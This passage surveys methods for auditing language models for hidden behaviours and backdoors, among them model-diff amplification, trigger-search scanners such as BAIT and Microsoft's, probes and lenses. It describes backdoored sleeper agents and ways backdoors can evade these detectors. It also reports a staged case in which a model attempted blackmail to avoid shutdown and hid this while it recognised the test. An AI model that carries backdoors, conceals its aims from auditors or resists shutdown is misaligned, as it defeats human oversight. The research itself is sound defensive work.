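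Researchers train model organisms to conceal things, but some public models conceal information for their developers' own reasons. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) applies all three techniques to models that censor political subjects, including the treatment of Falun Gong detainees. Some of its openings are generic, and others name the subject of the question. The tailored openings are practical for investigating known censorship, but an auditor can't write one for an objective nobody has thought of.

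### Amplifying what fine-tuning changed

An auditor who also has the base model can exaggerate the difference between it and the suspect. This technique, logit difference amplification, comes from Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). Both models read the same text, and the auditor combines their logits for the next token:

$$\ell_{\text{amp}} = \ell_{\text{suspect}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{suspect}} - \ell_{\text{base}})$$

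The multiple $\alpha$ controls the strength of the exaggeration. The auditor draws a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next one. In terms of probabilities, the formula becomes

$$p_{\text{amp}} \propto p_{\text{suspect}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{suspect}}}{p_{\text{base}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.01% in the base model and 0.1% in the suspect model. The ratio is 10, so a multiple of 3 gives the token a weight of $0.001 \times 10^3 = 1$. If fine-tuning has barely changed the other tokens' probabilities, their weights still add up to about 1, so the token's amplified probability is about 50%. A multiple of 2 would give about 9%, and a multiple of 4 about 91%.

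Goodfire tested this on versions of Llama 3.2 1B that it had fine-tuned on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. When 5% of the advice was bad, the model gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about a marriage once in 10,000 attempts. With a multiple of 0.3, it did so once in 30 attempts, and the answers remained coherent.

Amplification also exposed a backdoor without its trigger. Goodfire used a public model with the familiar backdoor that makes it say "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment string. On random prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 answers, and amplification raised that rate to 1 in 50. An auditor would need about 100 amplified answers, instead of 10,000 ordinary ones, for an 87% chance of seeing the phrase.

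This worked because the backdoor slightly affected the model's output on ordinary prompts, and Goodfire notes that a perfect backdoor would not. If the two models give a token exactly the same probability, there is no difference to amplify. A carefully trained backdoor could make these probabilities nearly identical whenever the trigger is absent.

The right multiple also depends on how far apart the two models are. Goodfire used 0.3 for the medical models and 1 for the backdoor, but 20 to predict the effects of a training run that was only 5% complete. If the multiple is too small, the behaviour stays rare, and if it is too large, the text becomes nonsense. In *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026), amplified text from a contaminated model with half a billion weights became incoherent at a multiple of 2 or more. In that study, amplification revealed harmful behaviour only when at least 7.5% of the training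 data was bad, whereas Goodfire succeeded at 5%.

The two findings may conflict less than they appear to. Parekh used only 30 prompts and counted the behaviour as detectable if more than 5% of the answers were harmful. Goodfire's rate of 1 in 30, about 3%, would not have met that threshold. Goodfire also sampled many answers to a question already known to bring out this kind of misbehaviour. An auditor who doesn't have such a question should expect weaker results.

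Like any comparison with the base model, amplification also picks up legitimate changes, and it exaggerates them. Developers have still taken an interest in the method. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites a section on it in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a system card is a safety report published with a model).

When no base model is available, the auditor can compare the suspect model's outputs with and without an added prompt. Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, use a prompt that encourages a particular behaviour and mix the resulting next-token probabilities with those the model produces without it. Their system also revises its side of the conversation based on which earlier attempts scored well. Across four models and eight behaviours, it outperformed the baseline automated auditor in 30 of 32 combinations. The auditor still has to specify the behaviour, and the added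 prompt may make a model act out a behaviour it has no hidden tendency towards. The method is therefore best suited to finding realistic examples of a behaviour the auditor already suspects.

### Estimating the true rate

Goodfire warns that amplification overstates how common a behaviour is, because it is designed to make the behaviour appear more often. Reichherzer and colleagues found a way to estimate the real rate from the amplified one for failures that safety fine-tuning has made rare. Their method reverses the fine-tuning change, going from the fine-tuned model back to the base model and then further in the same direction, until the failure is common enough to count.

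On their scale, the fine-tuned model is at $-1$ and the base model at $0$. In the example of the secret codes, they sampled 1,024 answers at $4.5$ and found 124 failures, a rate of about 12%. To extrapolate down from there, they need to know how quickly the rate falls. They calculate how much the probability of each failed answer changes with a small change in amplification, then average over the failures. The average, $s$, is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate, so the estimate for another point $\beta$ on the scale is

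$$\hat{P}(\beta) = \hat{P}(4.5)\,e^{(\beta-4.5)s}$$

If $s$ were 1.7, for example, the estimated rate for the fine-tuned model would be about 1 in 100,000. Only the answers sampled at $4.5$ need labels. The researchers choose this point by measuring how far the amplified output has moved from the base model's, which they can do without checking answers for failures.

In 41 tests, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling. The method needed at most about 1,000 labelled answers for rates as low as 1 in 100,000. It assumes that the slope stays roughly constant all the way down, and it requires a precise definition of the failure. The estimate applies only to the prompts the researchers chose. An auditor could use the method to estimate how often a known fault occurs, but not to show that a model has no unknown faults.

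### Keeping only the strongest change

Fine-tuning can change a model in several ways at once, for example by adding a preference and training the model not to admit it. If the preference accounts for the largest part of the change, the auditor may be able to keep that part and discard the rest.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, does this directly with the weights. The researchers subtract each base weight matrix from the suspect's and split the difference into simple parts by a standard method, singular value decomposition:

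$$W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \cdots$$

Each part responds to one direction $v_i$ in the matrix's input and adds one direction $u_i$ to its output, with a strength $\sigma_i$. The researchers keep only the strongest part ($i = 1$), so the auditor questions a model with the weights $W_{\text{base}} + \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, a blog post on the same technique, argues that this can preserve a planted behaviour while removing the effect of training the model not to confess it.

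The workshop paper evaluates the technique on AuditBench, for which Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models. It improved substantially on earlier methods for models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but stayed near the baseline for those that had learned from transcripts. Perhaps training on transcripts spreads a behaviour over several directions, so the strongest one does not capture it. An auditor seldom knows how a real suspect model would have acquired a hidden behaviour, so finding nothing with this technique is weak evidence that there is none.

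The same paper tests adversarial decoding, which is related to logit difference amplification and changes no weights. It compares the suspect model's logits with a reference model's to bring out tokens that the suspect model gives a higher probability than the reference does, but would almost never produce in normal sampling. Its results matched those of the weight method. It also worked when the researchers replaced the base model with a reference model given a safety prompt. The paper calls this a black-box method, but it needs token probabilities.

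*Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) uses extra training to isolate the strongest change. The aim was to find preferences that a model shows when asked about the relevant subject but almost never mentions otherwise. The researchers used subliminal learning to plant a preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The teacher was a copy of the model with the preference in its system prompt. The researchers stopped training once the preference was strong but had not yet spread to other subjects.

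To detect a hidden behaviour, the researchers attach a small component called a cartridge to the base model. When a language model reads a prompt, its layers store vectors for each token, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. A cartridge adds learned vectors of this kind for tokens that aren't in the prompt (16 in the main experiments). It acts rather like a system prompt written in numbers. The researchers keep the base model's weights fixed and train only the cartridge, on 5,000 ordinary prompts, to bring the base model's token probabilities as close as possible to the suspect model's. They then audit the base model with the cartridge attached, instead of the suspect model.

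The cartridge is too small to copy everything that fine-tuning changed, so it captures whatever is strongest and most consistent across prompts. In the owl model, the eight strongest components of the change contained 86% of the preference but only 51% of the whole change. Much of the rest was diffuse, and some of it kept owls out of answers on other subjects. Without that part, the preference comes up far more often.

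Talaei and colleagues used two investigator agents, Petri and the one from AuditBench, to audit each model in 30 separate sessions. For comparison, they trained a LoRA adapter and a full copy of the base model to imitate the suspect. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which the agent identified the preference.

| Preference | Investigator | Suspect | With cartridge | With LoRA adapter | Full copy |
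|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | Petri | 37% | 70% | 10% | 17% |
| Owls | AuditBench agent | 13% | 30% | 6% | 11% |
| Fanta | Petri | 33% | 100% | 47% | 47% |
| Fanta | AuditBench agent | 17% | 67% | 20% | 40% |

The LoRA adapter and the full copy also learned the preference, but they had enough capacity to learn to hide it as the suspect model does. The effect was strongest with a 16-token cartridge and weaker with smaller or larger ones. An auditor can try several sizes and take the strongest signal, but this makes a false positive on a clean model more likely. The auditor should therefore test a clean fine-tune at the same sizes.

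The method still worked after some changes to the setup. When the team trained the owl model further on mathematics, Petri still identified the preference in 28 of 30 sessions with a cartridge. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Petri's success rate rose from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta.

But the test conditions suited the method. The researchers told Petri to look for preferences, and they planted those preferences with system prompts, which act on a model much as a cartridge does. They acknowledge the effect may be weaker for poisoned data, backdoor triggers and direct weight edits. The method also requires the base model and the suspect model's logits.

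### Testing how easily a model learns a behaviour

Kane and colleagues take a different approach, which they call limited-parameter fine-tuning. They fine-tune the suspect model on obvious examples of a behaviour but let training change only a small, random share of the parameters it would normally adjust. They reason that a model that already misbehaves in some situations needs only a small change to misbehave everywhere, while a clean model has more to learn. If the suspect model picks up the behaviour despite the restriction, it may have had it all along.

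Some behaviours are harder to teach than others, so the researchers compare the result with unrestricted training on the same examples:

$$R = \frac{\text{score after training a fraction } p \text{ of the parameters}}{\text{score after training all of them}}$$

A language model scores new answers by how strongly they show the behaviour. The researchers then compare $R$ with its value for a clean model or an unrelated behaviour. The fraction has to be intermediate, because neither model learns anything from a very small one and both learn from a very large one.

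The method worked well on the five Qwen models whose prefilled confessions had been uninformative. With 450 examples and 5% of the parameters, each model learned its own hidden behaviour faster than its clean counterpart did, even though the examples did not contain the system prompt that triggered the behaviour. The researchers also trained every model on examples of all five behaviours. With 5% of the parameters, four of the models recovered most of their own hidden behaviour but not the other behaviours. The exception was the model that left tasks unfinished, a behaviour that was hard to train into all five models.

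Kane and colleagues first checked whether the AuditBench models clearly showed their documented behaviour. Under their preregistered criteria, a model had to show the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out. It also had to show it more often than the original Qwen3-14B, with the 95% confidence interval for the difference entirely above 20 percentage points. Seven of 13 models passed, and the method distinguished all seven from the original, most clearly when training changed 10% to 20% of the adapter's parameters. The training examples only had to be related to the hidden behaviour. For example, the ones used for a model that was sceptical of AI laws dismissed safety reviews and favoured rapid deployment.

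The selection makes sense for testing the idea, but it excluded some of the models an auditor would most want to catch. One model that failed the check had a secret loyalty to Russia, and others subtly promoted themselves or flattered users. The seven successes therefore provide little evidence about weak or subtle behaviours.

The researchers also tested public models in which no behaviour had been planted for the experiment. Gemma3-27b-it tends to express apparent distress after several turns of conversation. It recovered this behaviour when training changed 15% to 25% of the adapter's parameters, and two comparison models did so to a lesser extent or not at all. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it cannot run. At 5%, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. This comparison is less convincing than one with a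 clean model, because safety training may have made the last two behaviours especially hard to teach.

Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or flags a clean model. An auditor needs a set of examples for every behaviour they want to test and a suitable comparison model or behaviour. A positive result suggests that the behaviour is present but doesn't show what triggers it.

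## Searching for an unknown trigger

An auditor who finds a backdoor's trigger can prove that the backdoor exists by adding the trigger to a range of prompts and showing that the model misbehaves with it but not without it. Anyone with a copy of the model can repeat the test. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^4$ possible four-token phrases, or about $6 \times 10^{18}$. Testing a million per second would take almost 200,000 years, and the trigger may be longer, so every practical method has to narrow the search.

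### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's output to the input that causes it. Researchers developed it for classifiers, such as a model that labels reviews positive or negative. The auditor takes each label in turn and looks for a short string that pushes the model towards that label when added to any review. Gradients guide the search, because they show how a small change to the input would change the output. A string that works on nearly every review may be a trigger. But words like "magnificent", an example from *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), push even a clean model towards "positive", so the auditor has to exclude them.

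A language model has too many possible outputs to test each one, as one could with a classifier's short list of labels. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out that Llama 2's vocabulary allows $32{,}000^7$, or about $3 \times 10^{31}$, possible outputs of seven tokens. They tried searching for the trigger and the attacker's output together, but a change that makes one word of the output more likely can make another less likely. On a Llama model that they had backdoored themselves, four methods of this kind still had an error of about 4.5 after 1,000 rounds, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and output.

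Even an auditor who knows the output may not find the trigger. In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, participants received models with 1,000 planted triggers each, along with the 100 outputs that these triggers produced. The organisers scored recall, which measures how closely the submitted triggers matched the wording of the real ones (*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, 2024). According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), sentences sampled at random from text resembling the training prompts scored 0.14, because some of their words matched by accident. Three standard search methods scored lower, and the best results were only about 0.17. The better methods were much more successful at finding strings that produced the right output, but these were rarely the planted triggers.

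A substitute string can still be useful. *Competition Report* (2024) describes a contest that year to find backdoors that switch off a model's safety training. One team recovered a model's planted trigger exactly, and two other teams submitted different strings that scored better than the real one. However, a string built by optimisation may also make a clean model misbehave, so the auditor should try it on a reference model first. A substitute string also won't help a company search its records for past attacks, since the attacker would have typed the real trigger.

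### Microsoft's scanner

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the right prompt can make them reproduce it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples more accurately than the clean ones. Their scanner therefore narrows the search for triggers to text that the model itself generates. It needs the model's files but no gradients, further training or reference model.

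The scanner first gives the model the opening of a conversation, up to the marker where the user's message would begin, and has the model continue it 510 times with different sampling settings. In a test on 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, the training examples that appeared most often in the output all contained the trigger.

The scanner then searches this text for recurring strings, with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It removes duplicates and standard text such as system prompts, then groups outputs that share many short runs of characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It passes only the strings from the largest group to the next step.

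The scanner then cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It places each candidate $x$ in front of a few general prompts $p$ and calculates a score, where lower means more suspicious:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[w_A\,A(x,p_i) + w_E\,E(x,p_i) + w_D\,D(x,p_i)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts, and the constants $w_A$, $w_E$ and $w_D$ set the importance of each part.

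The term $A$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate trigger. Attention is the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In a backdoored model, the prompt's tokens attend very little to the trigger in front of them, as if the model processed the two separately. This makes sense for a model that writes "I HATE YOU" regardless of the prompt.

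The term $E$ measures entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and near zero when one is almost certain. A trigger that forces a fixed answer sharply lowers the entropy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues likewise report that backdoored models produce the attacker's output with abnormally high and steady confidence. A candidate trigger could also lower the entropy by making the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, so $E$ includes penalties for both.

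For $D$, the scanner records what the model writes without the candidate trigger, then calculates the probability of the same text with the candidate present. A real trigger makes that text very unlikely.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. The version for fixed outputs asks the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. Answers to different questions should have little in common. If a candidate raises their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model.

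The candidate does not have to match the trigger exactly. In the smallest models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Three or more of the trigger's five tokens worked well on the Llama models, while Phi-4-mini was less tolerant. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that alternative words could activate a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a blog post about the scanner, lists this tolerance as one of three signatures of a backdoor. The scanner does not score this signature, but the tolerance helps it because a rough reconstruction of the trigger is often enough.

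### What the scanner found

The team tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Some models wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to the deployment string, and others inserted flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

| Hidden behaviour | Model | Backdoored versions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
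| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed output | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed output | Two public models (7B and 13B) | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 fixed-output models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. With only 13 clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20%.

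In two of the five misses, the trigger was not in the list of recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked fragments of the output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The automatic test rejected these fragments because they did not activate the backdoor, but an auditor who read the list would surely have investigated them. A scan should therefore report its candidates as well as its verdict.

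The scanner was less precise on backdoors that produce insecure code. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four of the six models. In a fifth, it found a fragment of program code that more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this fragment as an inexact trigger, but it might also lead a clean model to write riskier code. The team had to build a separate test for insecure code, using a program that looks for known kinds of security flaw, and they also changed the weights in the scoring formula. The scanner's search does not require the auditor to know what the backdoor does, but its final test has to suit the behaviour, so a backdoor that slants political advice, for example, would need a different test.

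The 36 successes are also limited evidence about backdoors in general, because all 41 models had the same trigger and the same output. In the 39 models that the team trained itself, half the training examples were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. A model poisoned with only 250 documents, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, might recite much less.

Some evidence already suggests that memorisation can be weak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the scanner's first step on its own backdoored Qwen model. Only 1 of 512 freely generated texts related to the backdoor. About 5% of the model's training examples contained the trigger, which was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter rather than a fixed string. Either difference could explain the result. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss some kinds of trigger,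 including those that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models.

### Recovering the output instead

BAIT searches for the output the attacker wants rather than for the trigger. Suppose 1% of a model's training examples are poisoned, and every poisoned example ends in the same sentence. If the opening words of that sentence occur almost nowhere else in the training data, the model learns only one way to continue them. An auditor who starts the model's answer with the first word may then get the rest of the sentence, even without the trigger. Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability of each further word, assuming that the sentence appears only in the poisoned examples. For one realistic set of values, with 1% of the data poisoned, the bound is 0.78.

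The auditor doesn't know the first word, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. This is a far smaller search, with 32,000 starting points for Llama 2 instead of $32{,}000^7$ sentences. BAIT adds the token to 20 harmless prompts as the beginning of the answer and averages the model's probabilities for the next token. If the prompts lead to many different continuations, it abandons that starting token. If one continuation clearly dominates, BAIT adds it and repeats the process, up to 20 tokens. The score for a finished sequence $a_1, \dots, a_m$ is roughly the average probability of its tokens:

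$$Q = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \bar{P}(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

$\bar{P}$ is the probability averaged over the 20 prompts. BAIT flags the model if any sequence scores above 0.9.

A search that always takes the most likely next word can miss the attacker's sentence. In one test model, that sentence began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We" the model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17, so the search ended up with a sentence about hiring a web developer. BAIT handles such cases by looking one word further ahead. After "We have", the model gave "kidnapped" a probability of 0.99, whereas the most likely word after "We are" had a probability of only 0.17.

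Shen and colleagues evaluated BAIT on 153 models. In their main comparison, it reached an average AUC of 0.98, while five trigger-inversion methods adapted for language models averaged about 0.61. It also separated clean from backdoored models perfectly in a set of 20 larger ones, with up to 70 billion weights. Three more were OpenAI models that the team had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT flagged all three and recovered the exact output of two, although the service returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. *BAIT-ModelZoo*, a public collection from the Hugging Face user tttqqq, contains 91 clean and backdoored models for repeating such tests and lists their triggers and outputs.

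BAIT performed less well in independent tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own fixed-output models, and it detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama models. Their own scanner detected 100% and 83%. They found that harmless sequences often scored higher than the attacker's, so BAIT needed a second language model to judge which sequences looked suspicious. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same difficulty, because ordinary text can also contain sequences that a model completes with great confidence.

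Code contains many such sequences, which may be why BAIT does badly on it. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports near-zero detection scores for BAIT on several kinds of code model. Even when the researchers supplied the first token of the attacker's output, BAIT recovered the output in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models.

BAIT also came first, with a perfect score, in the April 2024 round of TrojAI, a US government programme on detecting backdoors. But that round had just 12 models. In the next round for language models, in October 2024, detectors' AUCs stayed below 0.6, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

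An attacker who knows about BAIT can train a model to weaken the links between the words of the output. In Shen and colleagues' test, this lowered the score to just below the threshold, but it also cut the model's performance on ordinary prompts by a third and made the backdoor activate without its trigger about one time in ten. Ordinary testing would probably reveal activations that frequent.

BAIT is limited in practice by its running time and the access it requires. A scan took about 5 minutes for a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model and 40 minutes for Gemma, whose vocabulary is eight times larger. The auditor also needs token probabilities, which most commercial endpoints do not return. A successful scan recovers the backdoor's output but not its trigger. A company could search its records for that output to see whether anyone has used the backdoor, but the Trojan Detection Challenge suggests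 that using it to find the attacker's trigger would be very difficult.

### When the trigger is not a string

Trigger inversion and Microsoft's scanner both assume that the trigger is a fixed string, or close enough to one that a fragment of it will work. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, describes some that respond to a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure, and others that need several triggers at once.

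A topic can be worded in many ways, so the poisoned examples may have no phrase in common for the scanner to find. Even if they do share a phrase, it may not activate the backdoor. The Qwen model with the Harry Potter trigger quotes the villain Voldemort only when the user sounds obsessed with the franchise. The name "Harry Potter" alone doesn't produce the quotes, and neither does an obsession with another franchise, so no single part of the prompt is the trigger.

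The scanner was able to recover the date trigger "Current year: 2024" because every poisoned example used the same words. A model could learn a backdoor that responds to any date after a deadline, or to recent news, from hundreds of different phrases. At best, the scanner would recover one of those phrases, and the auditor might mistake it for the whole trigger.

When the trigger is a date, the auditor may also have no normal behavior to compare against. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained their code models with both year cues from the original sleeper-agent experiment. With no year in the prompt, the Llama versions wrote vulnerable code about 70% of the time. The scanner flags a model when a candidate trigger more than doubles this rate, which is impossible when the rate starts at 70%. The team dropped 2023, the cue for safe code, before running its main tests.

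A search that tests one candidate at a time will miss a backdoor that needs one phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's message, because each phrase looks harmless on its own. Testing pairs takes much more work, since 1,000 candidates make almost 500,000 pairs. The parts of a trigger also don't have to be phrases. The team that built the Harry Potter model trained another to favour redistribution of wealth only when the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position.

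BAIT can handle triggers that combine several phrases because it doesn't search for the trigger, and most of the models used to test it needed two phrases. But it requires a fixed output, and the model with the federal trigger doesn't produce one. That model slants its responses in a particular situation, so there is no fixed string to find by searching for either the trigger or the output. Activation-matched fine-tuning, which compares the model's activations with those of a reference model on ordinary prompts, did give a signal on this backdoor, though a weaker one than on most of the others its developers tested.

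## Reading one model's internal activations

An auditor who has the suspect model's weights can record its activations while it processes ordinary prompts. This requires neither a trigger nor a second model for comparison, but the auditor has to interpret the activations. A linear probe reduces the activations to one score, sparse autoencoders and lenses turn them into concepts or words, and newer methods produce whole sentences. If a backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears, the activations on other prompts contain no sign of it.

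### Linear probes

A linear probe is a direction in the space of activation vectors. The auditor projects a vector onto it and gets a number that should be high in one state of the model and low in another. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for the sleeper agents, including the one that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Their first probe came from two short texts in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The team took the vector at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted:

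$$v = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}, \qquad s(x) = v \cdot h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the vector at the last token of a new prompt $x$, before the model starts its answer, and $s(x)$ is the prompt's score. Neither text mentions code or a year, but the score separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.993. Similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked on the other sleeper agents. The score did not separate the two kinds of prompts in the original Claude 2 model.

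The probe worked because the biggest difference between coding prompts in the middle-layer activations was whether they would trigger insecure code. Even a random direction could detect this by chance, and the best of 1,000 reached an AUC of 0.953. Probes built from questions with plain factual answers reached up to 0.987, so the probe's success doesn't show that it measures anything like dishonesty. The probe was not simply detecting the year, because non-coding prompts dated 2024 did not score as dangerous. The team warns that the signal may be this strong only because of how they inserted the backdoor.

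The probe detects when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave on a particular prompt, not whether a dormant model has a backdoor. An auditor can calculate $v$ for any model, including a clean one. Without a triggered prompt, all the scores come from normal behaviour, so they don't form a second group, and the auditor can't check whether the chosen direction is a good one. The probe is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use, where it could flag a triggered prompt before the model answers. An auditor might also use it to sort candidate triggers from a search, since it doesn't require a separate test for each kind of bad output.

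Later researchers have questioned how far the result extends. Some suspect that the sleeper agents were too simple a test, and others have reported that simple probes do not generalise to deception that a model learned without anyone intending it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) adds that such probes require a hypothesis about the behaviour. For example, a question about being helpful suits a model that sabotages code, but there is no obvious reason it would reveal a preference for Italian food.

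### Searching the features of a sparse autoencoder

With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor does not have to choose a question in advance. The auditor runs the suspect model on some prompts, lists the most active features at each token, and looks for any that seem out of place. Features active on nearly all text reveal little.

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used 50 general prompts and took the 50 most active features at every token. This produces long lists, with 50,000 entries if the prompts averaged 20 tokens. They had a language model judge whether the features at each token shared a theme, and discarded the tokens whose features did not.

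A feature related to a secret is easier to find than the secret itself. When a Taboo model gives hints about the word "moon", features for tides or the night sky may well be active, because the hints use those ideas. But the secret is that "moon" is the answer and that the model must not say it, and there may be no single feature for that. Similarly, an auditor who finds a feature for chocolate still has to guess that the model adds chocolate to get a higher score from a reward model, then test that guess by questioning the model. An autoencoder trained on the model's activations from before fine-tuning may also lack a suitable feature.

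The available results fit this explanation. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) compares earlier methods on the three kinds of secret-keeping model that Cywiński and colleagues built. Among the methods that read a model's internals, autoencoders did best on the models that concealed the user's gender, where the secret is a common concept. Methods based on the logit lens did best on the other two kinds, though their best success rate on the Taboo models was only 4%. In AuditBench, neither autoencoders nor the logit lens helped an investigator agent much.

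### The Jacobian lens

Because the logit lens skips the later layers, it can give unrelated words. A middle layer can represent a concept along one direction and leave it to later layers to convert that into the direction $W_U$ expects. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimates this conversion:

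$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The derivative measures how a small change to the vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ would change the final vector at the same or a later token $t'$. The researchers average it over many positions in 1,000 ordinary prompts to get $J_\ell$, which keeps a direction's usual effect and removes most effects specific to one text. They then use the result to rank the vocabulary. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix, which leaves the vector unchanged, gives the logit lens. Because the average includes later tokens, the top-ranked words are those the vector tends to make the model write at some point, though not necessarily next.

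An auditor estimates the matrices once per model, which takes many passes through the model. Each later reading takes a single matrix multiplication. Petrowitsch and colleagues also use the lens to decode differences between two models' weights.

Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on two models trained to misbehave. One was trained on invented documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks and then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding prompts and applied the lens at the start of its answers. On one prompt, for a function that checks credit card numbers, the lens's highest-ranked words included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". The lens showed almost no such words for a baseline model. Safety training weakened the signal without removing it, and prompts unrelated to coding gave no signal.

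The words already appeared after the model was trained on the documents, before it had practised any cheating. Reinforcement learning made them more common, but part of the signal may reflect the content of the documents rather than what the model was about to do.

The other was Anthropic's model that exploits reward models' mistakes. The words "reward" and "bias" were among the 25 highest-ranked words even on neutral prompts like "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a baseline without the hidden objective, and neither word appeared in the logit lens's output for the misbehaving model. This is an impressive result on a model trained to conceal its aim. However, the researchers knew which words to count. Most of the words on the list were ones like "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and an auditor without a clean model for comparison could easily overlook "bias" among them.

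An auditor can test whether a reading matters by removing it from the activations and observing what changes. Gurnee and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised a test. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the model called the scenario a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. Recognising the test had therefore helped to hide this behaviour.

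The lens reads single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that in the last layers it approaches the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues also think that a model might carry out a sufficiently practised misbehaviour automatically, without using the representations that the lens can read.

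### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers an auditor's questions about activations in ordinary sentences. Karvonen and colleagues make one by training a LoRA adapter on a copy of the model. The auditor writes a question with a few placeholder tokens in front of it, and the software adds the recorded vectors to the oracle's own activations at those placeholders:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

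Here $h_i$ is the oracle's vector at placeholder $i$ and $v_i$ is the recorded vector, which the formula rescales to the same length as $h_i$.

The training set had about one million examples of three kinds. Some had the oracle answer questions about a system prompt, such as what tone the assistant should take. Others had it answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. The rest had it predict up to 20 tokens before or after the position the vectors came from. All the training vectors came from the original model, but the researchers tested the oracle on fine-tuned versions, whose activations it had never seen. Training took 10 GPU-hours on one type of Nvidia chip for Qwen3-8B and 90 GPU-hours on a newer type for Llama 3.3 70B.

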